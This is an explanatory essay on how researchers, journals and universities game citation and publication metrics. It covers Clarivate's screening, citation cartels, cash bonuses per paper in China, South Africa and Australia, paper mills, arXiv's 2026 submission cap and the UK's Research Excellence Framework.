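Clarivate publishes the longest-running figures on this kind of gaming. It suppresses journals and also compiles an annual list of Highly Cited Researchers. It picks candidates from among researchers who wrote papers in the top 1 percent by citations for their field and year, then removes those whose records show warning signs such as excessive self-citation, membership in a group that repeatedly cites one another, implausibly many papers or a history of misconduct. Universities care about the list because it feeds into the Academic Ranking of World Universities.

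| Year | Researchers excluded | Journals denied an impact factor | Changes in coverage or screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | — | 33 | — |
| 2021 | about 300 | 10 | — |
| 2022 | about 500 | 3 | Researchers checked against a database of retractions |
| 2023 | over 1,000 | 4 | Wider filters for researchers; no mathematics list |
| 2024 | over 2,000 | 17 | 7,200 more journals |
| 2025 | about 2,400 | 20 | Same criteria for every researcher; mathematics list back |
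| 2026 | — | 8 | — |

The figures for researchers come from Clarivate's *The continuing evolution of the Highly Cited Researchers list* and Retraction Watch's *Math is back as Clarivate boosts integrity markers* (2025). *2026年度全球高被引科学家名单发布* (王 and 宛, 2026) counts 6,802 people on the November 2026 list and describes the screening, but doesn't give the number of exclusions.

Exclusions rose eightfold in four years, which could reflect more candidates manipulating their records, Clarivate catching a larger share of them, or both. If 1,500 candidates cheat every year, Clarivate will exclude 300 when it catches a fifth of them and 1,350 when it catches nine tenths. Clarivate changed its screening in at least three of the four years. In 2022 it began checking names against Retraction Watch's database of retracted papers. In 2023 it added filters for extreme output, self-citation and unusual patterns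 of group citation, according to Times Higher Education's *Over 1,000 excluded from highly cited researcher list for ‘fraud’* (2023).

The 2025 change is the most revealing, because the criteria stayed the same. Analysts had previously applied some of them by hand, and only to particular regions and disciplines, but in 2025 Clarivate applied them to everyone, largely by algorithm. It also discarded the highly cited papers of people it had excluded the year before over integrity concerns. The share of listed researchers who kept their place the next year fell from about 70 percent to 60. Scientists can't have changed their habits that much in a year, particularly as the list draws on 11 years of papers.

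This also makes the earlier differences between fields hard to interpret. In 2024 engineering had the highest exclusion rate, at 8.9 percent, while Clarivate excluded one person in space science. Engineers may game their citations more, or analysts may have examined them more closely. Clarivate attributes the rise in exclusions to both more manipulation and better detection tools. Applying the 2025 screening to the 2021 candidates would help a lot in separating the two causes.

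The number of journals Clarivate suppresses each year shows no trend. Part of the jump in 2024 came from the 7,200 journals it had just added to its reports, a spokesperson told Retraction Watch (*Seventeen journals lose impact factors*, 2024). Of the 17 journals suppressed that year, six had cited themselves too much and 11 were suspected of colluding (citation stacking), according to Pesquisa FAPESP. In 2025, Clarivate suppressed 16 for self-citation and four for stacking. Its reports cover more than 20,000 journals, so even in 2025 it suppressed only about one in a thousand.

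Probably more than one journal in a thousand manipulates its impact factor. Clarivate suppresses a journal for self-citation only when the self-citations distort its rank. It ranks every journal with and without self-citations and measures how far each one moves. In every journal it suppressed for this in 2025, self-citations made up about half or more of the citations counted, and in one they made up 92 percent. A journal that raises its impact factor by a fifth by coercing authors to cite it is far below that level.

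The *International Journal of Surgery* received an impact factor for 2022 even though the three guideline papers supplied 22 percent of it. *Chemical Methodologies* lost its impact factor because one donor journal supplied 17 percent. One possible reason for the difference is that the citations to the guidelines came from several sister journals, so no single pair stood out.

Clarivate's heavier penalty is to put a journal on hold, which means that it stops indexing new papers from the journal while Clarivate's editors review it. *Heliyon*, a very large journal that publishes in all fields, spent 20 months on hold and retracted more than 650 articles before Clarivate readmitted it in May 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Clarivate removes hold on mega-journal Heliyon after internal audit, 650+ retractions*. Clarivate also put Agha's former journals on hold, but not until a week after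 journalists published their analysis.

### Why Clarivate dropped mathematics

In 2023 Clarivate left mathematics off its Highly Cited Researchers list. David Pendlebury, Clarivate's head of research analysis, told Retraction Watch that one topic had come to dominate the field's list and that this "had all the markings of people gaming". The list no longer identified the most influential mathematicians, and excluding individuals was not enough to fix it.

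Mathematicians publish relatively few papers and cite sparingly, so a mathematics paper needs few citations to reach the top 1 percent in its field. Suppose a three-year-old paper needs 20 citations to get there in mathematics and 200 in molecular biology. Ten mathematicians who each write two papers a year could get one another's papers into the top 1 percent within a year by citing them in every new paper. Ten biologists doing the same would produce only a tenth of the citations needed.

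Mathematics is also divided into many small topics, and people in one seldom cite work in another. A leading number theorist may have only a few dozen potential citers. In a more connected field, widely used papers would collect more citations than a small group could arrange. Clarivate concluded that even a small increase in activity in certain niches could obscure all the other topics.

Places in the top 1 percent are also limited. If mathematicians publish 50,000 papers in a year, 500 of them qualify, and each paper that a cartel pushes in displaces another. Domingo Docampo, a mathematician at the University of Vigo in Spain, had documented the result. He found that universities with little tradition in mathematics had overtaken places such as Princeton and UCLA in the number of highly cited mathematics papers, *Science* reported in 2024.

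Mathematics returned in 2025 with 65 researchers. Once Clarivate had removed the papers of people it had excluded in 2024, the dominant topic no longer crowded out the rest. Clarivate also asked Docampo to check its nominees. Docampo and colleagues had developed an algorithm that weights each citation by the quality of the work it comes from, so a hundred references from obscure papers may count for less than a few from respected ones. They ran it on the nominees, and the results agreed with Clarivate's.

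That agreement is reassuring about the 65 people on the list, but both methods may have missed the same people. Weighting citations by quality also favors mathematicians whose topics are already prestigious. Honest mathematicians also lost a credential for two years because Clarivate couldn't distinguish them from the others.

### Telling a small specialty from a cartel

On a map of who cites whom, a small research field can look just like a cartel. Suppose only eight people study a family of deep-sea worms. Nearly all the citations to their papers come from one another, because nobody else writes about these worms. They also review one another's manuscripts and sometimes write papers together.

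Sami Sajjadifar, whose company publishes *Chemical Methodologies*, made this kind of defense when the journal lost its impact factor. In an appeal seen by Retraction Watch (2025), he attributed the citations from *Applied Organometallic Chemistry* to "genuine scientific overlap" and recent breakthroughs, and denied any ties to that journal. Wiley, which publishes *Applied Organometallic Chemistry*, said its own investigation had found no integrity issues. Clarivate does not accuse suppressed journals of wrongdoing. It describes suppression as a statistical analysis, separate from its editors' decision on whether to keep indexing a journal.

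Timing is the most useful clue to a journal cartel. The worm specialists will cite the paper that first described a species for as long as they work on it, while a cartel of journals gains nothing from citations to older papers. Overlap between two chemistry journals explains why one would cite the other often, but not why 87 percent of those citations went to papers from the two years that counted. That pattern can also have innocent explanations, such as a topic that took off recently or a young journal with few older papers to cite. Timing does not help identify cartels of individual authors, because a citation to a paper of any age raises a scientist's total.

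Detection algorithms compare the number of citations within a group to the expected number. In *Detecting anomalous citation groups in journal networks*, Kojaku, Livan and Masuda (2021) built CIDRE, an algorithm for journals. It estimates how often each pair of journals should cite each other, given their size and the research community each belongs to, then looks for groups that exchange far more citations than that. Worm journals are expected to cite each other, so CIDRE should not flag a specialty that it recognizes as a community.

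This works only if the algorithm identifies the communities correctly. If it groups the worm specialists with marine biologists in general, their citations to one another will look excessive. Conversely, if a cartel has lasted long enough, the algorithm may classify it as a community of its own and include its traded citations in the expected number.

Kojaku and colleagues tested CIDRE against journals that Clarivate had suppressed. CIDRE flagged more than half of them in the year of suppression or earlier, but missed a sizable minority. It also flagged many groups that Clarivate had not suppressed. Some of these may be undetected cartels and others honest specialties, but no independent list of real cartels exists to check them against.

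False alarms would be a problem even for a much better test, because cartels are probably rare. Suppose 100 of 20,000 journals belong to cartels, and a test catches 80 percent of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest journals. It flags 80 cartel members and 199 honest journals, so about seven in ten flagged journals are honest. A stricter test that flags only 0.1 percent of honest journals would wrongly flag about 20, but it might catch only 40 of the 100 cartel members. Clarivate seems to have chosen a strict test. Quaderi told 张 that it is very conservative about opening a quality review, and that 85 percent of the journals it does review lose their place in the index.

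Quaderi described the other 15 percent as having cleared their names, which would make them false alarms. Some may be, but *Heliyon* was also reinstated, and it had to retract hundreds of articles first. These reviews also cover much more than citations, so the figures are only a rough guide to how often Clarivate wrongly suspects a cartel, and they don't measure how many cartels it misses.

Detecting manipulated citations ultimately requires someone to read the papers. The fake preprints could be identified because their references had nothing to do with their text, which no citation count would have shown. In a comment on the report about the 2025 suppressions, Alexander Magazinov, who looks for suspect papers, wrote that one person had received at least 809 citations from just six articles in *Applied Organometallic Chemistry*. If that is right, some of the journal's odd citations may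 have come from a few authors without any arrangement between editors. A chemist could settle this by checking whether the six articles use the work they cite, but checking a whole database that way would take far more chemists than any organization employs.

Clarivate avoids the problem in its list of researchers by rewarding only broad influence. In *Celebrating excellence, elevating integrity standards*, Clarivate notes that leaving someone out does not necessarily signal a concern about integrity, and may mean only that too narrow a group of people cites their work. This rule is fair for a prize meant to honor worldwide influence, but a funder interested in a small field, such as the study of deep-sea worms, can't use it because it would reject the few people who work in that field.

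## Payment per paper

Some universities and governments pay for papers directly. Authors can raise their paper counts more easily than their citation counts, because they don't need anyone else to cite them. An author may receive a cash bonus for a published paper, usually from their own university. Under a funding formula, the government pays a university for each paper its staff publish. The university can then pass the money on to the authors, set publication quotas or hire people who publish a lot. Its scientists have no new reason to publish if it spends the money on something else, such as the library, and doesn't tell them about it.

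### What a price per paper rewards

An author who is paid a fixed amount per paper gains from publishing another one whenever the payment outweighs the time, money and risk of getting caught. The paper only has to be good enough for some eligible journal to accept it.

Suppose a university pays $1,000 for any paper in an indexed journal, and a chemist has enough results for one solid paper. Getting another paper out of the same data takes 30 hours, or $600 if the chemist values an hour at $20. Three thin papers bring in $3,000 and take $1,200 of extra work, which leaves $1,800, compared with $1,000 for the single paper. The chemist also has a reason to skip repeating the measurements, which would take 40 hours and earn nothing, while another paper takes only 30. If a company sells authorship of a fake paper for $700, the chemist profits from buying it as long as the expected cost of getting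 caught is below $300.

Now suppose the university pays $5,000 for a paper in a top journal and $400 for any other. Three thin papers earn $1,200, which only covers the extra writing. The single solid paper, with a one-in-five chance at a top journal, is worth $1,320 on average, so the chemist keeps the results together. Even a weak paper with a 3 percent chance at a top journal is now worth sending there first, because that chance is worth $138 and reformatting the paper takes perhaps two hours. Faking a striking result also becomes more tempting, because it can now earn 12 times as much as faking a dull one, whereas under the flat price it earned no more.

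Giving every publication the same credit can have the same effect as paying the same amount for each. *The effect of the Indonesian higher education evaluation system on conference proceedings* (Purnell, 2019) describes promotion guidelines that encouraged Indonesian academics to publish in international indexes but did not distinguish journal articles from conference papers, which are often quicker and easier to publish. The share of conference papers in Indonesia's output then rose far above global norms, and no other country in Southeast Asia had a similar rise. More of the conferences also took place in Indonesia. Newer guidelines give journal articles slightly more weight.

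### National incentives and submissions to *Science*

*Changing Incentives to Publish* (Franzoni, Scellato and Stephan, 2011) uses the journal *Science*'s records of 110,870 submissions from 2000 to 2009. It covers 30 countries, 11 of which introduced a national incentive to publish during those years. It compares submissions from each of those 11 countries before and after the new policy with the trend elsewhere, adjusting for spending on university research.

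| Incentive | Countries | Change in submissions | Change in papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses to authors | China, South Korea, Turkey | +46% | −2% (not significant) |
| University funding | Australia, Belgium, Denmark, Italy, New Zealand, Norway | +24% | +21% (not significant) |
| Salary and promotion | Germany, Spain | +12% | +34% |

If submissions rise by 46 percent and acceptances stay the same, the acceptance rate falls by about a third. Franzoni and colleagues found a fall of that size in countries with cash bonuses, but it was no longer statistically significant once they adjusted for international collaboration and for which countries *Science*'s editors came from.

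The estimate of cash's effect on acceptances is very imprecise because *Science* accepts so few papers from most countries. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of nearly half to a rise of more than three quarters, so acceptances may have risen as fast as submissions. The common summary, "cash does not work", is therefore too strong. The estimate for career incentives is more precise, but it is based on only two countries.

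The evidence that cash raised submissions is better, although the estimated size of the effect depends on the adjustments. When Franzoni and colleagues adjusted for each country's total output of papers instead of its research spending, and also for collaboration and editors, the estimated effect of cash fell from 46 percent to 28 percent. Adjusting for total output is reasonable because China's output was growing quickly at the time, but it may also remove part of the real effect, since bonuses could have raised total output.

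The ranked price in the example would produce more submissions, because submitting requires little of the author and might win a large bonus. *Science* published about 800 research articles a year throughout the period, so most of the extra submissions could only be rejected, after taking up editors' and reviewers' time.

Franzoni and colleagues say that they cannot test for causality and that other reforms may have accompanied the incentives. A reader of The Scholarly Kitchen's *Are cash bonuses the right incentive for science authors* (2011) similarly argued that bonuses may be just one sign of a general pressure to publish, and that this pressure drives the submissions. The choice of journal is also a limitation, because a flat price per paper should mostly increase the number of papers in undemanding journals, and that increase would not appear in the records of *Science*.

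### Cash bonuses at Chinese universities

Around 1990, the physics department at Nanjing University began paying authors $25 for each paper indexed in Web of Science. Nanjing then published more indexed papers than any other Chinese university for seven years in a row, and other universities copied the policy. *Publish or impoverish* (Quan, Chen and Shu, 2017) covers 168 bonus policies that 100 Chinese universities issued between 1999 and 2016 for the natural sciences, engineering and medicine. Payments for a single paper ranged from $30 to $165,000. In 118 of the policies, only the first author was eligible for payment.

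Thirty-one policies paid a flat price. Most of the others paid by the journal's impact factor or by a ranking based on it, and 15 took account of a paper's own citations. Flat prices became less common over time, and the gap between the top and bottom of the scale widened. These are average payments at 40 universities:

| Journal | 2008 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* or *Science* | $26,212 | $43,783 |
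| *PNAS* | $3,156 | $3,513 |
| *PLOS ONE* | $1,096 | $984 |
| *LIBRI*, a low-ranked library science journal | $650 | $484 |

Universities paid 40 times as much for a paper in *Nature* as for one in *LIBRI* in 2008, and 90 times as much in 2016. By then many had enough indexed papers and wanted more prestigious ones. Less prestigious universities changed more slowly, and they issued 60 percent of the flat-price policies. In 2016 they paid an average of $1,661 for a paper in *PLOS ONE*, while elite universities paid $401.

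The bonuses were large compared with salaries. Quan and colleagues put the average professor's salary at about $8,600 a year and a new professor's basic salary at about $3,100. They adjusted the salaries, but not the bonuses, for purchasing power, so the comparison understates how much a bonus was worth to a Chinese professor.

Between 2004 and 2009, one professor at Heilongjiang University published 279 papers in a single crystallography journal, about one a week, and collected more than half of all the bonuses the university paid. According to Quan and colleagues, the professor's laboratory kept finding new crystal structures and reporting them there. This was effort shift rather than fabrication, since the structures were publishable results and long-term projects would have paid less.

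Quan and colleagues credit the bonuses with China's rapid growth in papers, but they did not test whether universities that paid more also published more. China's indexed papers increased about 18-fold between 1995 and 2013, while its research and development spending increased 34-fold, so the growth may have happened without bonuses. They also point out that published corrections to Chinese papers rose from 2 in 1996 to 1,234 in 2016. This is weak evidence of fraud, because honest authors also correct their mistakes.

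In February 2020 China's education and science ministries told universities to stop paying cash bonuses for indexed papers, and to judge scientists on a few representative works instead of paper counts and impact factors. It is hard to tell how many universities complied, because bonus policies were internal documents, some confidential, and a university could relabel a bonus as performance pay. China's output of papers kept growing after 2020, but its research budget grew too.

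Demand for papers to put on a CV seems to have outlasted the order. *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of medical residents at large hospitals in southwest China in 2022 and 2023. Of those who responded, 46.7 percent said they had bought or sold papers, let someone else write one for them, or written one for someone else. Without an earlier figure for comparison, the survey cannot show whether the order reduced the practice, but it suggests that ending bonuses is not enough to end it while people still need papers for a job or a promotion. Repeating Quan and colleagues' survey at the same 100 universities and matching the answers to each university's publications would be a much better test.

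### South Africa's subsidy

South Africa's higher education department pays universities a subsidy for each article in a journal on its approved lists. In recent years the subsidy has been more than 100,000 rand per article, divided between universities if the authors work at different ones. The amount is the same for leading and obscure journals. Many universities pass part of the money on to the authors as income or research funds.

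The easiest way to earn a flat payment per paper is to publish in a predatory journal, which charges authors a fee and prints nearly anything without real peer review. The paper earns the subsidy only if the journal is on an approved list, but some predatory journals were on it. In *The extent of South African authored articles in predatory journals* (2017), Johann Mouton and Astrid Valentine counted 4,246 papers with South African authors published between 2005 and 2014 in 48 journals they judged probably or possibly predatory.

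The subsidy is a plausible cause, but the count does not establish it. Academics in countries without any subsidy also publish in predatory journals, sometimes to satisfy promotion rules and sometimes because they were deceived. Researchers could test this by comparing South African universities that pass the money on to authors with those that keep it, or by checking whether South African authors abandon a journal once the department takes it off the lists. The department has removed suspect journals, but it kept the flat price and was still paying the subsidy in 2024.

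### The dispute over Australia

Australia began including publication counts in its university funding formula in 1995. In *What happens when funding is linked to publication counts?*, Butler (2004) calculates that a refereed article was worth 761 Australian dollars to a university in 1996 and 3,307 in 2002. A book was worth five times as much as an article. An article in *Nature* earned the same as one in a journal few people read. Butler reports in *Modifying publication practices in response to funding formulas* that many universities passed the money on to the departments or individuals who had earned it.

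The government set aside a sum, A$88.9 million in 2002, and divided it by the number of publications, so the payment per article depended on how much all the universities published. If every university had published 10 percent more that year, an article would have been worth about A$3,007 and no university would have gained. But a university that did not increase its output while the others did would have lost money.

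Butler sorted scientific journals into four equal groups by how often other papers cited their articles, then tracked Australian universities' share of the world's papers in each group. Between 1989–93 and 1996–2000 that share changed as follows:

| Journals, by citation rate | Growth in Australian universities' share |
|---|---|
| Top quarter | 28% |
| Second quarter | 15% |
| Third quarter | 55% |
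| Bottom quarter | 100% |

During the 1980s the shares had hardly moved, except in the third quarter. Butler checked several other explanations for the growth. Newly created universities accounted for less than a third of it, and staff numbers grew no faster than before. Hospitals, government agencies and the national research organization CSIRO, none of which received money under the formula, had no turning point at that time. Nearly every field of science followed the pattern, though output in the physical sciences also grew strongly in the top quarter.

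Butler's earlier paper, *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications*, had linked this growth to a fall in quality. Australia ranked sixth of 11 rich countries for the citation impact of its papers in 1988 and tenth by 1993.

In *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*, van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandstrom (2017) repeated Butler's analysis with longer time series and reached the opposite conclusion. They found that Australia increased both its share of the world's papers and their quality after the reforms, and that a decline was hard to find even in a reconstruction of Butler's data. In their view, if paying for output affected quality at all, it improved it.

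Some of this disagreement comes from what each side means by impact. Suppose a country publishes 100 papers in each quarter of the journals, and papers in the four quarters average 8, 4, 2 and 1 citations. Its 400 papers have 1,500 citations, or 3.75 each. If its output then grows by Butler's percentages, it has 598 papers and 1,994 citations. Total citations have risen by a third, but the average has fallen to 3.33, even though no paper is worse than before and the country publishes more in the best journals. A government that wants more useful science overall might be happy with that, unless the extra weak papers took time away from better ones.

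This cannot settle the whole dispute, because van den Besselaar and colleagues say the average improved too. Their argument about timing is strong. The formula did not count publications until 1995, and even the 1996 payments were for papers from 1993 and 1994. Scientists had probably done most of the work for a 1993 paper before universities began reporting their publications that year. Australia had already fallen to tenth by then. The formula could have caused that fall only if universities acted on it years in advance.

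According to Purnell's summary, Butler replied that universities knew about the changes and were responding well before the government formally introduced them. In a 2003 paper, Butler had also blamed a wider "culture of evaluation" in universities, and compared two universities that had adopted new research strategies in the late 1980s. An early response is plausible, but it makes the formula's effect harder to test, because a decline at almost any date could then count as a response to the formula.

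Butler also rejected the assumption that a paper in a low-impact journal is a poor paper, and pointed out that Australians were also publishing more in high-impact journals, though that output grew more slowly. The growth in lower-impact journals is the stronger of Butler's two findings because it covers the years when the formula came in, but it does not establish that Australian science got worse.

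Changes in the database could also have produced some of the growth. *An Australian "productivity boom"?* (2018) raises the possibility that an apparent rise in Australian output reflects wider coverage of journals. If Web of Science adds a journal in which Australians already publish, Australia's count goes up without anyone writing more. The hospitals and agencies provide a partial check, but their scientists may publish in different journals than university scientists do.

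The formula may also have led scientists to choose indexed journals over others. Government auditors accepted any journal in the index as peer-reviewed, while universities had to prove that other journals were. An author who switched to an indexed journal would have raised Australia's count of indexed papers without writing an extra one. Butler thought indexed journals were the easiest option for universities, but studied only papers in the index, so the study cannot show how many authors switched.

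Later comparisons have not resolved the question. *Quantity versus quality in publication activity* (2023) found that regions with more papers also tended to have higher citation impact, which fits van den Besselaar and colleagues' view. But a rich region with good laboratories would have both regardless of what its government paid per paper. *Science of science* (2022) points to Norway, whose formula pays more for publications in an upper tier of outlets. Citation impact did not fall there, and output did not shift toward lower-impact journals, which the review attributes to the tiers. *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?* argues that the evidence in the study comparing the two countries contradicts its conclusion. If Australia's flat payment per paper did no harm, Norway's good results are not evidence that tiers are needed.

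National totals are unlikely to settle this. *Science of science* points out that a convincing account has to trace the effect from national policy to individual scientists and back to the national figures. That would require complete publication lists for the same scientists from the mid-1980s to about 2005, including papers outside the index, and a record of when each university began to pass the money on and to whom. If Butler is right, scientists whose departments started paying them should have published more in lower-impact journals soon afterwards, and similar scientists in departments that did not pay should not have. Citations to each paper, rather than to its journal, would show whether their best work suffered. Counting only journals that the index covered throughout would remove the database problem.

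In 1999, without waiting for better evidence, the government proposed dropping publications from the formula because counting them seemed to have increased volume at the expense of quality. The universities objected. More than half of them, especially the smaller ones, got more than the notional 10 percent of their formula money from publications, and one got over 40 percent. The government kept the measure, and by 2002 an article was worth three times as much as in 2000. Central Queensland University complained that it spent more on collecting and checking its list of publications than it earned from them.

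### Paper mills and brokers

Paper mills mass-produce low-quality or fake papers and sell them to people who need publications, often by selling individual places on the author list. Brokers get these papers into journals. Richardson and colleagues looked for traces of both mills and brokers in the published record.

ARDA, an Indian broker, lists journals in which it guarantees publication. Archived copies of its website show that the list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. Scopus, an index similar to Web of Science, covered 39 of the journals listed in 2020 and later dropped 13 of them (33 percent), compared with 0.5 percent of its journals overall. When an index dropped a group of listed journals, ARDA often replaced them with new ones.

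One would expect this if ARDA's customers work for institutions that give credit only for indexed papers. The papers' subjects seem to matter much less. A journal on HIV care published an article about roasting hazelnuts, and in the five journals that Richardson and colleagues examined closely, 34 to 99 percent of the articles were outside the journal's subject.

Some editors appear to help. *PLOS ONE* names the editor who handled each article, so Richardson and colleagues could calculate how many retracted or publicly criticized papers each editor would have accepted by chance. They flagged 45 of more than 18,000 editors, either for accepting far more of these papers than expected or for having their own submissions handled unusually often by flagged editors. Those 45 had handled 1.3 percent of the journal's articles but 30 percent of its retracted articles. Twenty-five had also written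 papers that the journal retracted. A group of the flagged editors sent most of their submissions to one another, which looks more like collusion than individual carelessness.

Richardson and colleagues also combined several experts' lists into a collection of 32,786 suspected paper-mill products. The annual number of suspected papers doubled every 1.5 years, while the number of all scientific papers doubled every 15 years. This growth rate for mill papers may be too high, since more people now look for fake papers and have better tools. Richardson (2025), in *A do-or-die moment for the scientific enterprise*, acknowledges that the collection is uneven across fields and years, and that there is no standard definition of a paper mill. The total of 32,786 is probably too low, because most experts believe that the great majority of mill papers remain undetected.

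None of this shows that cash payments are the cause. Richardson and colleagues describe competition for jobs and funding in which employers judge people by papers and citations. Their data don't distinguish a professor collecting a bonus from a doctor who needs one paper for a promotion. Authors in the five journals came most often from India, Iraq and Indonesia, where promotion rules may matter more than bonuses.

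The aftermath of China's 2020 order doesn't clearly show how much cash matters. Papers that share duplicated images, a common sign of a mill, did drop sharply after that year: about 21 percent of the 2,213 papers in that part of the study dated from 2020, and only 6 percent from 2021. But the sample isn't limited to China, people often take years to notice a duplicated image, and mills can stop reusing images. To measure the effect of cash, researchers would need to know who bought papers before and after a particular university stopped paying cash for publications.

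### The falling cost of a paper

AI has made papers much cheaper to produce. In the example at the start, an extra paper took 30 hours and cost the chemist $600. If a language model cuts that to three hours, the cost falls to $60. At $400 for a paper in a minor journal, splitting the results into three papers would then earn $1,080 after subtracting the cost of the extra writing, much closer to the $1,320 from publishing them together. A bonus that was too small to encourage padding in 2020 may therefore be large enough now.

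On October 1, 2026, the preprint server arXiv, where scientists post papers without waiting for peer review, limited each submitter to two papers a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* announced the cap and called it a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Nobody gets paid for posting on arXiv, so the increase is better evidence that papers take less work to produce than that rewards have grown. Some of the increase must also be good work that scientists finished faster with AI, and the cap restricts that work just as much.

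Submissions still rose in October, to 42,152, Times Higher Education reported in November. A cap of two papers a month allows each submitter 24 a year, far more than most scientists write, and co-authors can presumably take turns submitting. The cap also does little to stop many people from each posting one thin paper.

Paper mills may change what they sell as papers become easier to write. An author who can generate a passable paper in an afternoon no longer needs to buy one, but still needs an indexed journal to accept it. Brokers like ARDA already sell acceptance separately.

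## National research assessments

A government that pays a flat price per paper will pay for anything an undemanding journal prints. Since 1986, the United Kingdom has instead asked experts to read the work and has paid for what they think is good. It does this through a research assessment, a periodic national review of university research that decides funding or standing. It ran the Research Assessment Exercise (RAE) six times up to 2008, then replaced it with the Research Excellence Framework (REF), which it held in 2014 and 2021 and will complete again in 2029. *Performance-based research funding* (Banal-Estañol, Jofre-Bonet and colleagues, 2023) describes the UK system as widely considered the oldest and largest of its kind.

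The British system is a good test of whether human judgement stops gaming, because people do the scoring. Splitting a paper in three should not impress a panel that reads all three parts. But universities still choose much of what the panel sees, and most of the gaming has happened in those choices.

### How scores become money

Universities submit work in 34 subject areas, and a panel of experts in each subject judges it. According to REF 2029's *Guidance on Submissions* (2025), research outputs such as papers and books make up 55 percent of the score in the 2029 round, case studies of the research's effects outside universities 25 percent, and statements about strategy, people and research environment 20 percent. A department submits 2.5 outputs for each full-time research post, so one with 20 posts submits 50.

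Panels rate outputs from four stars, for "world-leading" work, down to unclassified. They don't use a citation formula, though some consult citation data. *Final REF 2029 guidance arrives* (Roberts, 2026) reports that panels in medicine, science and engineering will use such data in 2029, as will one panel in the social sciences, but no panel in the arts and humanities will. *Comment* (Silverman, 2009) gives the case for limiting its use, reporting that the members of an earlier panel agreed unanimously that relying on metrics would bias both the assessment and the behavior of the people assessed.

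The results guide about £2 billion of funding a year. Arnold, Simmonds and colleagues (2018) explain that universities can spend this kind of funding as they see fit, which they cannot do with project grants. A four-star paper earns four times as much as a three-star one, according to *On the Rigour of Scientific Writing* (2024), and since 2014 lower ratings have earned nothing.

Universities also care about league tables, which rank them by their average number of stars. The funding formula rewards risk more than the tables do. Suppose a scientist can choose between a safe project that will earn three stars and an ambitious one that will earn four if it works and two if it fails. The ambitious project brings in more money on average if its chance of success is above 25 percent, but it earns more stars on average only if that chance is above 50 percent.

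Some universities seem to prefer safe projects. Groen-Xu and Coveney (2023), in *The REF is ruining UK research*, write that many institutions want staff to aim for three-star papers because they are cheaper to produce. Academics at leading universities also told Groen-Xu and Coveney that they had been discouraged from entering new fields because results would not be ready in time for the next REF. If these accounts are typical, this is effort shift, and expert reading doesn't prevent it because panels don't see the projects that researchers avoided.

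### How publication followed the rules

For the 1992 round, the funding bodies asked for total publication counts, and British scientists substantially increased the number of articles they wrote. For the 1996 round, the funding bodies announced a shift from quantity to quality, and scientists gradually published more in journals with a relatively high citation impact.

Before the 2001 round, universities raised the number of staff who counted as active researchers, partly by encouraging people to write papers together, or at least to sign them together. The staff's joint productivity did not rise. For example, two lecturers who write two papers each can put both names on all four, so that each has four papers to show. If the second author contributed little, this only relabels the same work.

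These patterns come from national totals without a comparison country. Co-authorship was growing in most countries in the 1990s, so the last pattern is the weakest evidence of gaming. The first two are harder to attribute to other causes, because scientists changed their behavior when the criteria changed.

### Leaving weaker staff out

In REF 2014 universities chose which researchers to enter, and each of those had to submit four outputs, according to Times Higher Education's *Lord Stern’s review of REF*. Suppose a department has ten researchers whose work would all earn four stars, six who would earn three and four who would earn two. If a four-star researcher brings in four units of money and a three-star researcher one, the department's options look like this:

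| Researchers entered | Average stars | Units of money |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 3.30 | 46 |
| All but the two-star researchers | 3.63 | 46 |
| Only the four-star researchers | 4.00 | 40 |

Leaving out the weakest four loses no funding and moves the department up the tables. Leaving out the next six as well loses 13 percent of the funding, which a university might accept for a perfect average. Either way this is relabelling, since everyone in the department does the same research as before. The average improves just as a surgeon's patient death rate falls when the surgeon turns away dangerous cases.

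Publishing the share of staff each department entered would have exposed the practice. *Throwing Out the Baby with the Bathwater* (2015) reports that England's funding council planned to publish these figures in 2008 but decided not to after the Russell Group, which represents elite research universities, threatened legal action.

### Moving staff to teaching-only contracts

*Building on Success and Learning from Experience* (Stern, 2016), an official review of the REF, proposed that universities enter every research-active academic. The funding bodies adopted this for 2021, requiring universities to enter all staff with "significant responsibility for research". Times Higher Education's *Teaching-only contracts up again as REF approaches* puts the expected increase in staff entered at 22,500 full-time posts. But a university could still exclude staff by giving them contracts without research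 duties. Critics had warned that the proposal would push research and teaching careers further apart (Social Science Space, *Academic Funding*, 2016).

The University of Suffolk reclassified about 100 people, roughly two-thirds of its full-time academics, as teaching only in the year before the REF census date. It confirmed that the change was related to the REF, Times Higher Education reported. The magazine's *Sudden shift to teaching-only contracts ahead of REF census* (2020) reports that the number of full-time staff without research duties rose sevenfold in one year at two institutions. Jo Grady, who led the main academics' union, told the magazine that universities often used these contracts to force people into different roles.

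The national figures are harder to interpret. Research Professional News' *Surge in number of staff with no research responsibility* reports that 26 percent of academics were on teaching-only contracts in 2015–16 and 35 percent in 2021–22. Times Higher Education's *Teaching-only contracts* (2021) puts the share at 32.4 percent in 2019–20, so it kept rising after the July 2020 census, when universities no longer had that reason to reclassify anyone. They may also have needed more teachers. The latest figures also count against the REF as an explanation. *Rise of teaching only contracts has reshaped the UK’s academic workforce*, a British Academy briefing by Thornborough, Roblero and Cullen on the social sciences, humanities and arts, reports a fall in teaching-only staff in 2024–25, just before the two years that will determine each department's size for REF 2029.

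It is also unclear whether reclassifying staff worked. Of the ten universities with the largest shifts towards teaching-only staff before REF 2021, six rose by 17 places or more in one ranking, but the other four fell. The analysis, which EdCentral reposted, found no obvious pattern overall.

Moving an academic to a teaching-only contract is relabelling if the academic keeps doing research unofficially. It leads to effort shift if the academic takes over teaching from colleagues, who then have more time for research that counts. For a lecturer who had only ever taught, the new contract is accurate, and many of the biggest moves to teaching-only contracts were at universities that mainly teach.

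### Hiring before the census date

REF 2014 credited a researcher's publications to whichever university employed them on one date in October 2013. A university could hire someone that September and submit four papers that another university had supported. *Judging a book by its cover* (2023) cites an allegation that universities hired more people on short-term contracts timed to the assessment, but the allegation is weaker evidence than the contract figures for teaching-only staff.

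Such hiring changes which university claims the papers but adds nothing to the country's research, unless the researcher actually moves and does better work in the new department. Competition for these researchers may also have affected pay. *Academic Salaries and Public Evaluation of University Research* (De Fraja, Facchini and Gathergood, 2016) uses a model of university pay to show how the assessment's incentives can explain the link between salaries and performance.

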